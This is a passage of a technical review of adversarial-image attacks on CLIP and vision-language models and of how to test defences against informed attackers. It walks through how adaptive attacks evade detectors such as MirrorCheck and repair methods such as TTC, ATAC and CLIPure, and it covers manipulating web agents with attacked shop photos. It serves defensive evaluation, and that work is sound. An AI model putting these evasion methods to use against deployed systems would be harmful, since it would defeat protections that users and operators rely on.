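| 0 (no attack) | 0.42 | 0% | 0% |
| 1/255 | 0.64 | 19% | 12% |
| 4/255 | 0.77 | 72% | 36% |
| 8/255 | 0.92 | 79% | 42% |
| 16/255 | 0.97 | 87% | 47% |

Similarity and success rise together, the opposite of what the conflict argument implies. Matching a picture also works better than matching the text, so the more effective attack comes closer to passing MirrorCheck. The experiment is limited as evidence about a detector, because Dou and colleagues used a single target text and measured similarity to the picture the attacker had optimized for. MirrorCheck would draw a new picture from the model's caption, and the similarity to that one would probably be lower.

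Fares and colleagues have a better argument for their stochastic version, which uses several randomly chosen encoders and adds noise to their weights. Different encoders represent images differently, so a perturbation that works on one may fail on another, and the noise keeps the attacker's gradient from exactly matching the encoder in use. However, the noise must be weak enough for the encoder to keep working, which limits how much it can disrupt an attack. Attacks on commercial models already optimize one image against several encoders at once, and experiments are needed to determine how many encoders one small perturbation can work on.

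### How the adaptive attack works

The attack that Fares and colleagues built has three parts. The first is a joint loss, which combines the two goals:

L = L_task + λ · L_detect

L_task is small when the model gives the output the attacker wants. L_detect is 1 minus the similarity between the attacked photo and the regenerated picture, averaged over the encoders. The weight λ sets how much evading the detector counts.

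The second part deals with the caption. A caption consists of separate words, so a tiny change to a pixel either leaves it unchanged or replaces a word, and neither gives a useful gradient. Fares and colleagues therefore trained a small network, the adapter, to translate the captioning model's internal features into those Stable Diffusion computes from a prompt. The attack uses the real caption to generate the picture and the adapter to estimate the gradient.

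The third part deals with the detector's random noise. The attacker cannot predict this noise, so they average the loss over many possible draws and look for a perturbation that works for most of them.

The adapter may weaken this test, because if its gradients are poor, the attack can fail even when the detector is weak. Fares and colleagues checked the adapter by generating pictures from its output, and these were coherent and matched the originals. This shows that the adapter preserves the subject of a photo, but not that its gradients are accurate. They also trained it only on features from 34,000 clean images, and an attacked image may have unusual features.

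### Two tests of MirrorCheck

The main test used ten pairs of an ImageNet photo and a target, and the protected model was UniDiffuser. The attacker ran 100 PGD steps with a perturbation limit of 8/255, optimizing against the pool of ten CLIP and OpenCLIP encoders from which the detector drew at random. With three encoders, detection accuracy was about 95% at the two lower noise levels. With seven or more, it was over 98% at every noise level. The lowest accuracy that Fares and colleagues mention is 71%, with one encoder at the highest noise level.

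A second test, in the paper's appendix, used a slightly different loss and varied what the attacker knew. The detector had one to five CLIP encoders, and the attack used an OpenCLIP encoder in place of each one the attacker did not know.

| Encoders in the detector | All known | All known, with noise | One unknown | One unknown, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
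| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Fares and colleagues conclude that accuracy remains high even if the attacker knows every encoder, but a detector with one known encoder performs close to chance (0.50), and one with five known encoders and no noise still misclassifies one image in four. Accuracy is high mainly when the attacker has to guess the only encoder, which suggests that much of the protection comes from secrecy. If the encoder is a public model, that protection is fragile because the attacker has only a few popular models to try.

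The attacker's task probably explains part of the difference between the two tests. One perturbation had to work for ten encoders in the main test, but for at most five in the appendix.

This does not explain why the adaptive attack in the main test was easier to detect than the ordinary one. Against the ordinary transfer attack on UniDiffuser, the stochastic version with seven encoders had an accuracy of only 0.908 to 0.915. An attacker who knows the detector can always use the ordinary attack instead, so knowing the detector should never make an attacker easier to catch. Either the ten pairs were easy by chance, or the adaptive attack was weaker than the ordinary one.

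With so few images, the result could be due to chance. If the test set contained ten attacked and ten clean images, a detector with a true accuracy of 91% would classify all 20 correctly about 15% of the time. A detector that catches all ten attacked images could still have a true detection rate as low as 74%, because a detector with that rate would catch all ten about 5% of the time. Repeating the test with other random seeds, as Fares and colleagues did three times, does not make up for the small number of images.

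The appendix also appears to use a small sample. All its accuracies are multiples of 0.05, as they would be with 20 images. If so, an accuracy of 0.75 is compatible with a true value from about 0.53 to 0.89, and the apparent benefit of noise with five encoders comes from two images. Both the main test and the appendix are too small to establish how well MirrorCheck resists an informed attacker.

### Did the attacks that were caught actually work?

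Detection accuracy also doesn't measure whether the attack succeeded. Suppose the adaptive attack turns the armchair's caption into nonsense that matches neither the photo nor the target. MirrorCheck will probably flag the image, and the test will count a detection, even though the attack had already failed to produce a caption about a sports car. An attacked photo that still gets its true caption counts as a miss, as in the ordinary tests, although that attack failed too. The important number is the share of attacked images that produce the attacker's output and also pass the check, which Fares and colleagues do not report.

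The average similarity between the target text and UniDiffuser's caption was 0.73 for the ordinary transfer attack and between 0.60 and 0.67 for the adaptive attacks. Having to evade the detector therefore weakened the attack, which partly supports the argument that evading the detector conflicts with matching the target.

In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the adaptive attacks kept much of the ordinary attack's effect. UniDiffuser's captions of unattacked photos had a similarity of about 0.40 to unrelated target texts. From that baseline, the adaptive attacks moved the captions roughly 60% to 80% as far toward the target as the ordinary attack did. Optimizing against more encoders did not weaken the attack further. The similarity was 0.60 with one encoder and 0.64 with five. Perhaps a perturbation that works on several encoders also transfers better to the captioning model.

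Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why testing with a joint loss often understates what an attacker can do. With one fixed weight between fooling the model and evading the detector, the attack may push the detector's score far past the threshold while the model still gives the right answer. They call this perturbation waste, because the attack used part of its perturbation budget on a goal it had already met. At each step, their attack works on whichever goal is still unmet and disturbs the other as little as possible.

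Bryniarski and colleagues tested their attack on four published detectors that nobody had broken before. It reduced the protected classifier's accuracy to 0% and the detector's AUROC to below 0.5 in all four cases. One of the detectors, the Honeypot defense, uses cosine similarity to compare a network's internal activations with a stored pattern, so its score resembles a consistency score. Its original evaluation reported an attack success rate of 2%, but Bryniarski and colleagues reached 100% with the same perturbation budget. The attack in MirrorCheck's appendix added the loss terms for fooling the model and evading the detector with equal weight, so it could have wasted much of its perturbation on a goal it had already met.

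### Response profiles under a detector-aware attack

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector, which examines CLIP's responses to 70 general prompts, also loses accuracy against attackers who take it into account. The table compares its AUROC for ordinary attacks on the ViT-B/16 encoder with its AUROC for detector-aware attacks on a variant of that encoder.

| Dataset and attack | Ordinary attack | Detector-aware attack |
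|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.989 | 0.824 |
| CIFAR-10, CW | 0.996 | 0.786 |
| CIFAR-10, Flow | 0.999 | 0.769 |
| STL-10, PGD | 0.980 | 0.860 |
| STL-10, CW | 0.982 | 0.814 |
| STL-10, Flow | 0.995 | 0.841 |

On CIFAR-10, Flow was the easiest attack to detect when the attacker ignored the detector and the hardest when the attacker tried to evade it. A defender therefore cannot use tests against non-adaptive attacks to predict which adaptive attack will be the most dangerous.

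Vashagh and Razavi-Far conclude that the detector retains substantial discriminative ability against detector-aware attacks, with average AUROCs of 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10. These averages make the detector look more useful than it would be in deployment, where false alarms must be rare. They do not report a true positive rate for these attacks, but we can estimate one by assuming that the scores of clean and attacked images follow normal distributions with equal spread. For the ordinary PGD attack, this gives a true positive rate of 93% at 5% false positives, very close to the measured 92.9%. For the detector-aware attacks, it gives about 31% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on STL-10, which would mean that most of the attacked images pass undetected.

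Under the same protocol, four detectors that use only image embeddings did worse, with averages between 0.648 and 0.752. The responses to the prompts may be harder to control, since an attacker has to keep 70 similarities and three altered copies looking normal. But the attack may also have been less effective against the more complicated detector. The paper says only that the attack procedure "includes detector-aware optimization", without giving its loss or showing how many attacks still fooled CLIP, so these averages are best treated as upper limits.

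A defender can respond by training the detector on attacks designed to evade it. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes this as a game in which the attacker adjusts the image to raise the detector's error and the defender adjusts the detector to lower it. This would be a natural next step for the response-profile detector, which ends in a small trainable network, but MirrorCheck has only a threshold to adjust.

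### CASCADE and poisoned training data

*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, August 2026) reports a more encouraging result on a related problem. Its method, CASCADE, looks for poisoned pairs of images and captions in the data used to train CLIP. The attacker adds a visual pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and replaces their captions with ones about a target, such as a banana. A model trained on these pairs later classifies any image with the trigger as that target.

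CASCADE works in two stages. The first uses a small network G, taken from a captioning model, to turn the image's embedding into a text embedding. It then computes

| cos(image, G(image)) − cos(image, caption) |

where each word stands for an embedding. The difference is small if the caption fits the image about as well as the text derived from the image does. The second stage takes the 100 most suspicious pairs and compares the captions of the remaining uncertain pairs with theirs, because poisoned captions about the same target resemble each other.

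Chen and colleagues attacked the first stage by optimizing a trigger that moves every image toward the average embedding of the target captions. They attacked the second by varying the captions, either paraphrasing them or writing new descriptions of the target. The last column shows how often the trigger still worked on a model trained on the filtered data.

| Attack | AUROC | Clean pairs flagged when every poisoned pair is caught | Attack success after filtering |
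|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (average of nine attacks) | 0.987 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Optimized trigger | 0.958 | 8.8% | 8.5% |
| Optimized trigger, paraphrased captions | 0.948 | 11.0% | 9.6% |
| Optimized trigger, new descriptions | 0.939 | 11.4% | 11.0% |

The AUROC falls by less than 0.05, far less than for response profiles. Even so, attack success after filtering rises from 0.1% to between 8.5% and 11%. Without filtering, the three adaptive attacks succeed in 79% to 90% of cases.

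The result provides little evidence about detecting adversarial images at test time. In CASCADE's setting, the attacker also writes the captions, so the text is not clean. The same trigger has to work on many images, while an ordinary adversarial perturbation only has to work on one. CASCADE can also compare suspicious pairs across a dataset of millions, whereas a deployed detector often has to judge a single image. Chen and colleagues state that their method does not readily extend to detection at inference.

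The attack optimized the trigger in CLIP's embedding space but did not target G, and Chen and colleagues suspect that this is why the first stage held up. An attacker who knows the whole defense could target G too. CrossFire suggests another possible improvement to the attack: moving the triggered images toward pictures of a banana instead of captions about one. G was trained on the embeddings of real pictures, so it might then translate the triggered images into text about bananas.

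### What a robust detector would imply

Detection seems easier than correct classification, because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference is smaller than it looks. Suppose a classifier with a detector is robust up to a budget ε, meaning that it classifies the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. It can then be turned into a classifier without a reject option that is robust up to ε/2:

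1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, return the predicted class.
2. If it rejects the input, search all images within ε/2 of the input for one that it accepts, and return that image's class.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker alters a clean photo of a cat by up to 4/255, and the detector is robust up to 8/255. The search in step 2 will always find an image that the detector accepts, because the clean photo is one and lies within 4/255 of the altered photo. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most 4/255 from the altered photo and therefore at most 8/255 from the clean one. Within that distance, the detector accepts only images that it classifies correctly, so the answer is "cat". By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

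This classifier cannot be deployed because searching every image within the budget is not feasible, but it can help check whether a detector's published results are plausible. Robust classifiers seem to be limited more by training data than by computing power, and the construction needs no additional data. Tramèr argues that if a detector's results imply a classifier far better than any that exists, those results deserve as much skepticism as a claim to have built that classifier.

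The check needs only published error rates. The accuracy of the implied classifier is at least

1 − FPR − FNR − R

where FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the share of attacks missed, and R is the model's error rate on clean images. Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far beyond the best one known. For example, one detector's results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 26/255 implied a robust accuracy of at least 80% at 13/255, where the best real classifier reached 44%. The main reason was that most of the detectors had never faced an adaptive attack.

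The theory fits well for defenses with mathematically guaranteed robustness, which no attack can reduce below the guaranteed level. On CIFAR-10, the best guaranteed classifier in the comparison reached 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and the best guaranteed detector reached 37% at 8/255, twice the perturbation budget.

The proof also works for captions, provided there is a rule for which captions count as correct. In its main adaptive test, MirrorCheck was 98% accurate on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so its FPR and FNR add up to about 4%. If this held for every perturbation within 8/255, there would be a captioning system that stays correct at 4/255 for about 96% of photos, minus those it captions wrongly even without an attack. The best ImageNet classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 30% robust accuracy at 5/255. The size of this gap is another reason to doubt the 98%, although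 a loose standard for captions would narrow it and the adaptive test included only targeted attacks.

Clean text can weaken this objection when it reveals what the image shows. If the user asks about "the armchair", a system that reads the query can easily be more robust than one that receives only pixels. A detector that uses an informative query should therefore be compared with a classifier that receives the same query. The theorem still applies, because the text stays the same while the attacker searches for a perturbation. This exception does not apply to MirrorCheck or to response profiles, because neither a caption from the attacked model nor a fixed list of prompts adds independent information about the image.

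The theorem does not cover adversarial patches, because patch size is not the kind of distance the proof requires. The theorem also does not rule out that a detector works as well as its developers claim.

### A checklist for a credible test

A defender who builds a detector, or has to judge someone else's, can check the following points:

1. **Knowledge.** The attacker should know every model, text and threshold in the detector, but not its random seeds.
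2. **Coverage.** The attack should target every stage of the detector at once, including any cheap first check like VALD's.
3. **An ordinary attack for comparison.** Run it on the same images. If the detector catches the adaptive attack more often, the adaptive attack needs fixing.
4. **Balance between the goals.** Try several values of λ, or an attack that works only on the unmet goal. One fixed weight is not enough.
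5. **Gradients.** If the attack relies on a stand-in for the caption, add one that does not. The attacker can generate pictures of the target text in advance and match their features in all the detector's encoders, much as AttackVLM does with one.
6. **Successes.** Count an attack as successful only if the model gives the attacker's output and the detector raises no alarm. Bryniarski and colleagues report this share at a false positive rate of 5%, and a service that rarely sees attacks should also measure it at 1% or lower.
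7. **Targets.** Include false captions that are close to the truth, not only random ones.
8. **Sample size.** To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, a test needs about 300 attacked images without a single success.
9. **Repeated attempts.** If the detector is random, let the attacker submit the same image several times. An image that passes 5% of the time has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.
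10. **Larger budgets.** Raise the budget until the attack succeeds. With no limit, the attacker could replace the photo with a real picture of the target, which a consistency check should accept. If the detector still catches everything, the attack is broken.
11. **Plausibility.** Put the error rates into Tramèr's formula and compare the result with the best robust classifier at half the budget.

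## Testing repair methods against attackers who know the repair step

A repair method changes the attacked image or its embedding before the model classifies it, so an attacker who knows the method needs a perturbation that still works after the repair. The attacker can still run PGD but has to compute the gradient through both the repair and the model. Many repairs are themselves optimizations, such as TTC's counterattack or CLIPure's search for a more typical embedding. Testers can easily lose part of the gradient when attacking these methods, which makes the defense look stronger than it is.

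### The gradient of an inner optimization

Suppose the repair starts from the attacked image's embedding z₀ and takes one step of size η to lower a function G, which is small for embeddings the defender considers normal:

z₁ = z₀ − η · ∇G(z₀)

The model then classifies z₁. The attacker wants to raise the classification loss L by changing the image, and with it z₀. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂z₀ = ∂L/∂z₁ · ∂z₁/∂z₀, where ∂z₁/∂z₀ = I − η · ∇²G(z₀)

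The identity matrix I represents the direct effect, since any shift in z₀ carries over to z₁. The second term contains the second derivatives of G and describes how the repair changes with its starting point. A repair with several steps has one such factor for each step, and the attacker needs their product.

The second term can disappear without any error message. By default, the machine-learning library PyTorch returns ∇G(z₀) as a fixed value, with no record of how it depends on z₀. The repair still works, but the attack computes ∂z₁/∂z₀ as I. *TARO* explains that the tester has to set `create_graph=True` to keep that record.

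An invented example with a one-number embedding shows the effect. Let η = 1 and G(z) = 0.75 · z², so that z₁ = z₀ − 1.5 · z₀ = −0.5 · z₀. The image starts at z₀ = 0.4, which the repair changes to z₁ = −0.2. The model makes a mistake if z₁ is above 0.1, and the attacker can move z₀ by up to 0.7.

| Gradient | Computed ∂z₁/∂z₀ | Attacker moves z₀ to | z₁ after the repair | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
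| Complete | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.15 | Wrong |
| Link cut | 1 | 1.1 | −0.55 | Correct |

With the link cut, the attacker moves in the wrong direction because this repair overshoots its goal, as the first step of CLIPure's cosine version also does. A larger budget takes the attacker further from success. With a smaller repair step, the attacker would go in roughly the right direction but less efficiently. Attackers average over random draws against randomized defenses, but that does not help here because every draw is missing the same term.

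A cut link amounts to accidentally running the BPDA attack, which also computes the gradient as if the repair had changed nothing. *TARO* lists results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 that suggest how much this approximation can matter. DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 81.40% against BPDA and 51.25% against PGD with a better estimate of the gradient. Score-Opt-N, a purifier that optimizes the image, had 90.07% and 65.62%. The attacks also differed in other settings, so the gradient may not explain the whole gap.

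### CLIPure with the complete gradient

*TARO*, published in May 2026, includes a corrected test of CLIPure on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. When the attack used the complete gradient, robust accuracy fell from 91.1% to 0.0% for the cosine version and from 88.0% to 0.0% for the diffusion version. Undefended CLIP also scores 0.0%, so neither version gave any protection.

The paper doesn't give a sample size for this test, but its default is 512 images. If none of 512 images is classified correctly under attack, the true robust accuracy is below 0.6% with 95% confidence. CLIPure's developers acknowledge that the original values were too high.

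CLIPure's text, "a photo of a.", stays clean because no image can alter it. However, an attacker who knows the text can compute its embedding and include it in the gradient when designing the attack.

*TARO* introduces a purifier of the same name that repairs images by optimization and uses no text. It kept much of its accuracy in a stricter test, so the correction does not show that every repair by optimization fails. In the main test, the attack approximated the gradient through the purifier with a single step, and the TARO-2 version reached 88.27% accuracy. When AutoAttack computed the gradient through the whole purification, accuracy was 71.09% on 128 images. The margin of error with so few images is about 8 points, so the drop is too large to be chance.

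However, the more complete attack was weaker than PGD against Score-Opt-O, a close relative of Score-Opt-N. Score-Opt-O scored 74.22% against the more complete attack and 64.96% against PGD. A long chain of steps can produce a gradient that is correct but too erratic to follow. Testers should therefore run both attacks on the same images and count an image as robust only if both attacks fail on it.

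### Adaptive attacks on TTC and ATAC

Researchers knew that test-time repairs were vulnerable before anyone applied them to CLIP. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), Croce, Gowal and colleagues showed that attacks designed for such defenses could defeat them on conventional image classifiers. Xing and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of TTC, which pushes an image's embedding away from its current position.

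They also derive an adaptive attack. It replaces the full counterattack with one step from random noise δ₀ and raises the classification loss of the result:

f( x + δ₀ + η · ∇‖ f(x + δ₀) − f(x) ‖ )

They write that this attack may break TTC but report no results for it.

In November 2025, Su and Balogh tested TTC and their own method, ATAC, against attackers who knew the repair step. ATAC corrects an image's embedding if flips and rotations of the image all shift the embedding in nearly the same direction.

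The tests used two attack strategies. The "lure" attack ensures that the repair activates and optimizes the image so that the repaired result is wrong. The "avoid" attack tries to keep the repair inactive and fool CLIP directly.

ATAC acts only if its consistency measure τ exceeds 0.85, and an on/off decision has no useful gradient. Both strategies therefore replace this decision with a gradual weight, 1 / (1 + exp(−40 · (τ − 0.85))). The weight is 0.12 at τ = 0.80 and 0.88 at τ = 0.90, so the attacker can tell which changes bring the repair closer to activating.

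These are the robust accuracies with a budget of 4/255:

| Dataset | TTC, ordinary PGD | TTC, lure | ATAC, ordinary PGD | ATAC, lure | ATAC, avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 9.06% | 0.83% | 86.27% | 5.83% | 11.25% |
| Caltech256 | 27.25% | 4.58% | 90.86% | 15.83% | 47.50% |
| Oxford Pets | 24.64% | 0.00% | 87.46% | 10.83% | 45.83% |
| Stanford Cars | 12.84% | 0.00% | 70.80% | 4.17% | 18.33% |
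| EuroSAT | 13.57% | 0.83% | 66.57% | 6.25% | 9.17% |
| DTD | 11.40% | 0.42% | 76.06% | 3.33% | 15.42% |
| Published average | 16.46% | 1.28% | 76.67% | 7.21% | 24.25% |

The published averages contain small errors. Averaging the six rows gives 79.67% for ATAC under ordinary PGD and 7.71% under the lure attack, and 1.11% for TTC under the lure attack. With either set of averages, TTC loses nearly all its robustness and ATAC loses about nine tenths.

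Every adaptive result in the table is consistent with a sample of 240 images per dataset. A sample of that size is enough to establish such large drops, but not to rank defenses that differ by a few points.

The TTC comparison has another weakness, because the listed settings limit the defense's counterattack to 2/255 in the adaptive test but 4/255 in the ordinary one. If the adaptive test really used the smaller limit, part of the drop comes from a weaker repair.

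However, the attack on TTC could probably have been stronger. The published algorithm computes TTC's counterattack from the sign of the gradient, as PGD usually does. The sign function is flat except where it jumps, so its derivative is zero. Even with `create_graph=True`, the attack's gradient therefore doesn't reflect how the counterattack will respond. An attacker could replace the sign with a smooth function when computing the gradient, much as Su and Balogh did with the threshold. Their attack reduced TTC to about 1% without this change.

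ATAC's remaining 7% to 8% is also an upper limit, because the attack ran for only ten steps. The avoid attack did worse than the lure attack on every dataset. Su and Balogh explain that raising the loss of the correct class tends to make the differences between the copies more consistent, and this consistency activates ATAC.

### The trace of the true label

The same effect explains ATAC's very high accuracy against ordinary attacks, whose perturbations contain a trace of the true label. Su and Balogh tested how much ATAC depends on this trace by varying how much information about the true label the attack puts into the image. They used 4,000 images from each of six datasets, four of which were not in the adaptive test.

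| Attack | CLIP, no defense | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted PGD, 4/255 | 0.0% | 81.4% |
| Untargeted PGD, 127.5/255 | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| Untargeted PGD, stopped at the first wrong answer | 0.0% | 54.1% |
| Moves the embedding away from its clean position, without using the label | 10.0% | 37.5% |
| Targeted PGD, toward a chosen wrong class | 0.2% | 35.4% |

ATAC averages about 58% accuracy on clean images from these datasets, and only the two untargeted attacks that ran to the end produced higher accuracy than that. With a targeted attack, accuracy fell by more than half. The drop was largest on CIFAR-100, from 86.3% to 18.0%, and smallest on STL-10, from 98.3% to 88.2%.

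The 88.7% accuracy in the second row is suspicious. A budget of 127.5/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to half the full range, enough to turn any photo uniform gray. No defense could reach that accuracy from what the images show, so the extra accuracy must come from the attack. The third row shows that an attacker can do better against ATAC with less effort by stopping early.

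None of these attackers took ATAC into account. The 35.4% measures how ATAC performs without most of the trace, and a targeted attack also designed around the correction would probably lower that figure further.

### What this means for text anchors

Results on PCAM, a two-class tissue dataset, suggest that SCC, the counterattack with a text anchor, may benefit from the same trace. Its published tests used two attacks, PGD and CW, both untargeted.

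The trace could also explain why SCC did worse on CIFAR-10 and PCAM when Liu and colleagues chose its anchor using CLIP's predictions for the clean images. Clean predictions should select better anchors than predictions made after an attack, so if they do worse, the attacked images probably contain information about the correct label that the clean images lack.

A targeted attack would remove most of this information. It could also make the anchor harm the defense by keeping the wrong class ranked first after SCC's warm-up counterattack. SCC might then do worse than TTC, which favors no class. This would be easy to test because only the attack's loss needs to change.

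Liu and colleagues report no attack optimized through the repair step, so SCC's robustness against an informed attacker is unknown. The results for TTC, on which SCC builds, are not encouraging. MAC, a later counterattack without a text anchor, kept 17.5% accuracy when its developers attacked it directly.

An adaptive test of SCC could start with a simple version of the lure attack. The class names are public, so the attacker can compute the anchor and optimize the image, averaging over the random noise, until a wrong class ranks first after the warm-up. The repair then pushes the image further toward that class. A second version should raise the loss of SCC's final prediction, replacing the sign function in each counterattack step with a smooth function. The attacker could also approximate the counterattack with a single step, as Xing and colleagues propose for TTC.

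### Purifiers on web pages

The same questions arise for vision-language models that act on web pages, where anyone who supplies a product photo can try to influence the model's choice. In November 2026, Lin and colleagues reported 85.0% accuracy for the purifier DC on attacked shop pages, but this figure applies only to attackers who do not know about the purifier.

The test protocol for informed attackers starts from a perturbation that already works without a defense and optimizes it for 60 more steps through the purifier. Where a purification step has no usable gradient, the attack uses BPDA. The protocol also includes two checks that would improve most tests of repair methods. One extends the attack to 180 steps to see whether it had converged. The other confirms that accuracy does not rise when the attacker's budget grows.

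The second check would have exposed the problem in two of the defenses above, because ATAC and, on Stanford Cars, the diffusion version of CLIPure became more accurate when the attacker's budget grew. The tester can also check the gradient directly, which takes little compute. The tester moves the input slightly along the computed gradient, runs the complete defense again with the same random numbers, and compares the actual change in the loss with the predicted change. In the one-number example, the cut gradient predicts that z₁ will rise, but it falls.

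An attacker who knows that images will be compressed can regain some of the success that compression takes away. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier attack on agents, PRAC, which succeeded in 93.3% of cases on the model Qwen3-VL. JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced this to 21.6%, but optimizing the image through the compression step raised it to 53.3%.

### Attack cost and limited access

One reply defenders have to results like these is that adaptive attacks take more computing time. Su and Balogh needed 0.65 seconds per image for the lure attack on ATAC and 0.15 seconds for the one on TTC, and they count the difference as an advantage of ATAC. But even at 0.65 seconds per image, an attacker can prepare 1,000 images in about 11 minutes.

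Diffusion purifiers can make attacks much slower. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, one run of DC with 200 denoising steps took 45.6 seconds on a shop page. An attack with 60 steps, each running the purifier once, would take at least 46 minutes. A version with four evaluations of the diffusion model took 1.05 seconds per run, which would shorten the attack to about a minute. The attacker only has to do this once for a photo that may stay online for months, whereas the defender has to run the purifier every time the agent opens the page.

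Long computing times can also weaken the evidence for a defense, because testers need many attacked images, while an attacker may need only one. To save computing time, the experiments in *TARO* used 128 images for the attack through the whole purification process and 64 per trial for the low-frequency attack.

The other reply is that attackers often lack access to the repair step. Xing and colleagues assume that the user adds TTC privately to a public model, so the attacker knows the model but not what happens to the image beforehand. This assumption is plausible when an attacker spreads one image widely without knowing which systems will process it, but less so when many people can query the service or the defense runs with its published default settings.

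An attacker may not need to know the exact repair settings. Lin and colleagues tested JPEG compression at quality 20 on questions about text in photos, with an attack budget of 8/255. A differentiable version of the compression kept accuracy at 70.6% against attacks prepared for qualities from 60 to 95. Accuracy fell to 58.5% when they added an attack prepared for qualities from 10 to 95, although that attack was not optimized specifically for quality 20. A defender who relies on secrecy therefore has to hide the type of repair as well as its settings.
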